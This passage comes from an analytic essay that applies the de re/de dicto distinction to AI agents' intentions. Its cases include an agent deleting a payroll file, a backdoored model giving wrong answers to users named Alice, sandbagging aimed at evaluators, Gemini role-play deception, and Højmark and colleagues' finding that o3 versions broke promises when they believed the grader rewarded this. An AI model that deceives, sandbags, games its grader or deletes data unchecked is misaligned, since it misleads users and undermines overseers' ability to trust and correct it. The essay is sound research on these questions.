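- The agent intended that the oldest file be deleted, whichever it was.
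- The agent intended, of hr_0417.db, to delete it.
- The agent intended to delete the payroll.

The report about the oldest file describes a *de dicto* intention, and the report about hr_0417.db describes a *de re* one. The report about the payroll is true on a transparent reading, because the payroll was hr_0417.db, but false on an opaque reading, because the agent did not know what the file contained.

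The *de dicto* intention, together with the belief that hr_0417.db was the oldest file, explains why the agent chose to delete that file. The *de re* report fits the command the agent gave but doesn't explain the choice. Saying only that the agent intended to delete the payroll suggests a motive it didn't have.

The *de dicto* report is also the better guide to what would have happened if the facts had been different. If another file had been older, the agent would have deleted that one instead of the payroll. Once the agent has listed the folder, prediction is harder. Suppose Noor restores an even older file before the deletion goes through. An agent still guided by the *de dicto* intention would check the dates again and delete the restored file, but one that had kept only the name hr_0417.db would delete the payroll anyway. Restoring a file at that moment would therefore test which intention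 was guiding the agent.

The report about the payroll matters most for blame, and so does how we read it. On the transparent reading, it identifies the harm and implies that the agent acted on the file it meant to, so this was not a slip like mistyping a name. On the opaque reading, it would amount to a charge of sabotage. The agent could hardly claim ignorance if it had opened the file and seen a list of salaries, but if it hadn't, blame depends on whether it should have looked.

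Noor wanted the oldest file deleted, but she had no particular file in mind, and no d-chain ran from hr_0417.db to her words "the oldest file". On Devitt's condition, we can't export her desire and infer that the payroll was such that she wanted it deleted. We can make the corresponding inference about the agent, because it had read the file's name. The agent could therefore have asked about that particular file before deleting it, although Noor could also have looked in the folder. People who think nobody can blame a piece of software can ask the same questions about whoever let it delete files unchecked.

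### Deception and its target

Deception is harder to establish than the deletion of a file, because it involves an intention about what somebody believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish something. This requires a target, and they remark that an agent without beliefs of its own can't really mislead. They argue that researchers don't yet have the clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour needed to test a deception detector.

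One of Smith and colleagues' doubtful examples is a model trained to give wrong answers if the user is called Alice. They think it is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to get Alice to believe anything. They compare it with a dog that whines as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs, however, acts on what she thinks her opponent will believe, and would play differently if she thought otherwise. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for models, in which researchers vary the prompt to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

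The same kind of test can show whether the model has a particular target. A model that meant to mislead one woman called Alice would not mislead other Alices, and would still mislead her if she signed in as "Ally". A model trained to react to the name would presumably give wrong answers to every Alice and right ones to Ally.

A deceiver doesn't need to have a particular victim in mind. A forger may want to fool whoever buys the painting, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test to mislead whoever decides about its release. Such intentions are *de dicto* with respect to the victim. Suppose a new evaluator takes over from Dana, who had been deciding about the release. This model would try to mislead the new evaluator, while a model that was out to mislead Dana herself might start answering honestly. Testing with only one evaluator could not distinguish the two models.

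Role-play makes the target especially unclear. In one scenario from the MASK test, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a possible breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of descriptions of its own posture and gaze. We might report that the model was trying to make the President believe that the documents were safe, but we can't export "the President", because no president was taking part in the conversation. The real reader was whoever ran the test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, and for the MASK scenarios it very often answered that the writer was an AI researcher or engineer. If it also took its reader to know that the scene was invented, it was no more trying to deceive that reader than a novelist is. Smith and colleagues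 caution that asking a model about a scenario may itself make the model notice that the scenario is artificial.

It can be just as hard to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that the instructions had really changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie. Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food or escape, and work out its belief from its behaviour. But a language model's goal and belief are both uncertain, so the same behaviour may fit several combinations of the two.

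### Whatever the grader wants

A *grader* is an automated process that scores a model's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse.

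Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's beliefs about the grader therefore affected its behaviour much more than the early version's did.

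Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish *de re* from *de dicto* intentions, so what follows is an extension of their work. On their definition, the grader may be the program that scores outputs in training, one that scores them in a test, or a monitor that watches the model after release. "The model wants to do whatever its grader rewards" can therefore describe either a model with the *de dicto* intention to satisfy its grader, whichever that is, or a model with a *de re* intention to satisfy one particular grader, such as the one that scored it in training.

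Suppose the training grader rewards finished tasks even if the model breaks a promise, and the monitor used after release rewards only kept promises. If each model knows which grader is present, we would expect this:

| Situation | Model that aims to satisfy whichever grader it has | Model that aims to satisfy the training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
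| After release, with the monitor | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| No grader at all | Has nothing to aim at | Breaks the promise |

The two models behave identically in training. Højmark and colleagues describe the approval that a reward-seeker pursues as "undefined" when no grader is present. That is true of the *de dicto* intention, because "my grader" then refers to nothing. The *de re* intention still has an object, because the model can aim to satisfy the training grader even when that grader is not scoring anything.

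Some of the study's examples suggest a *de dicto* intention. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. It seems to have tried to please a grader it knew only from this prompt, though it may have thought this grader was the one training it. In another example, the prompt states what a grader prefers, but the model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that. It defies the grader in the prompt to please one it believes is really scoring it. The researchers picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they don't show how often this happens.

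The promise-breaking results fit either kind of intention, because the documents didn't separate the grader that had trained the model from the one now scoring it. Researchers could separate them by training one copy of a model on documents in which its former grader rewards finished tasks and its present grader rewards honesty, and another copy on documents in which the two graders' preferences are reversed. If both copies followed the present grader, they would have the *de dicto* intention.

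It is also uncertain whether a model could have a *de re* intention about its training grader. The grader helped to shape the model's weights, so there is a causal link. But if the model knows the grader only through that effect, Devitt would treat "my grader" like "Jack the Ripper" and not export it. Kaplan would require a vivid conception of the grader as well as the causal link. Documents that named and described the grader could satisfy both.

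Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that reward-seeking has close relatives that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Reward-seeking itself can also be *de dicto* or *de re*. If a model has the *de dicto* aim of satisfying whichever grader it has, its developers can redirect it by changing the grader, but so can anyone who convinces it that they are the grader. If it has the *de re* aim of satisfying the training grader, an impostor has to pass for that specific grader, and installing a better monitor after release won't change the model's aim.
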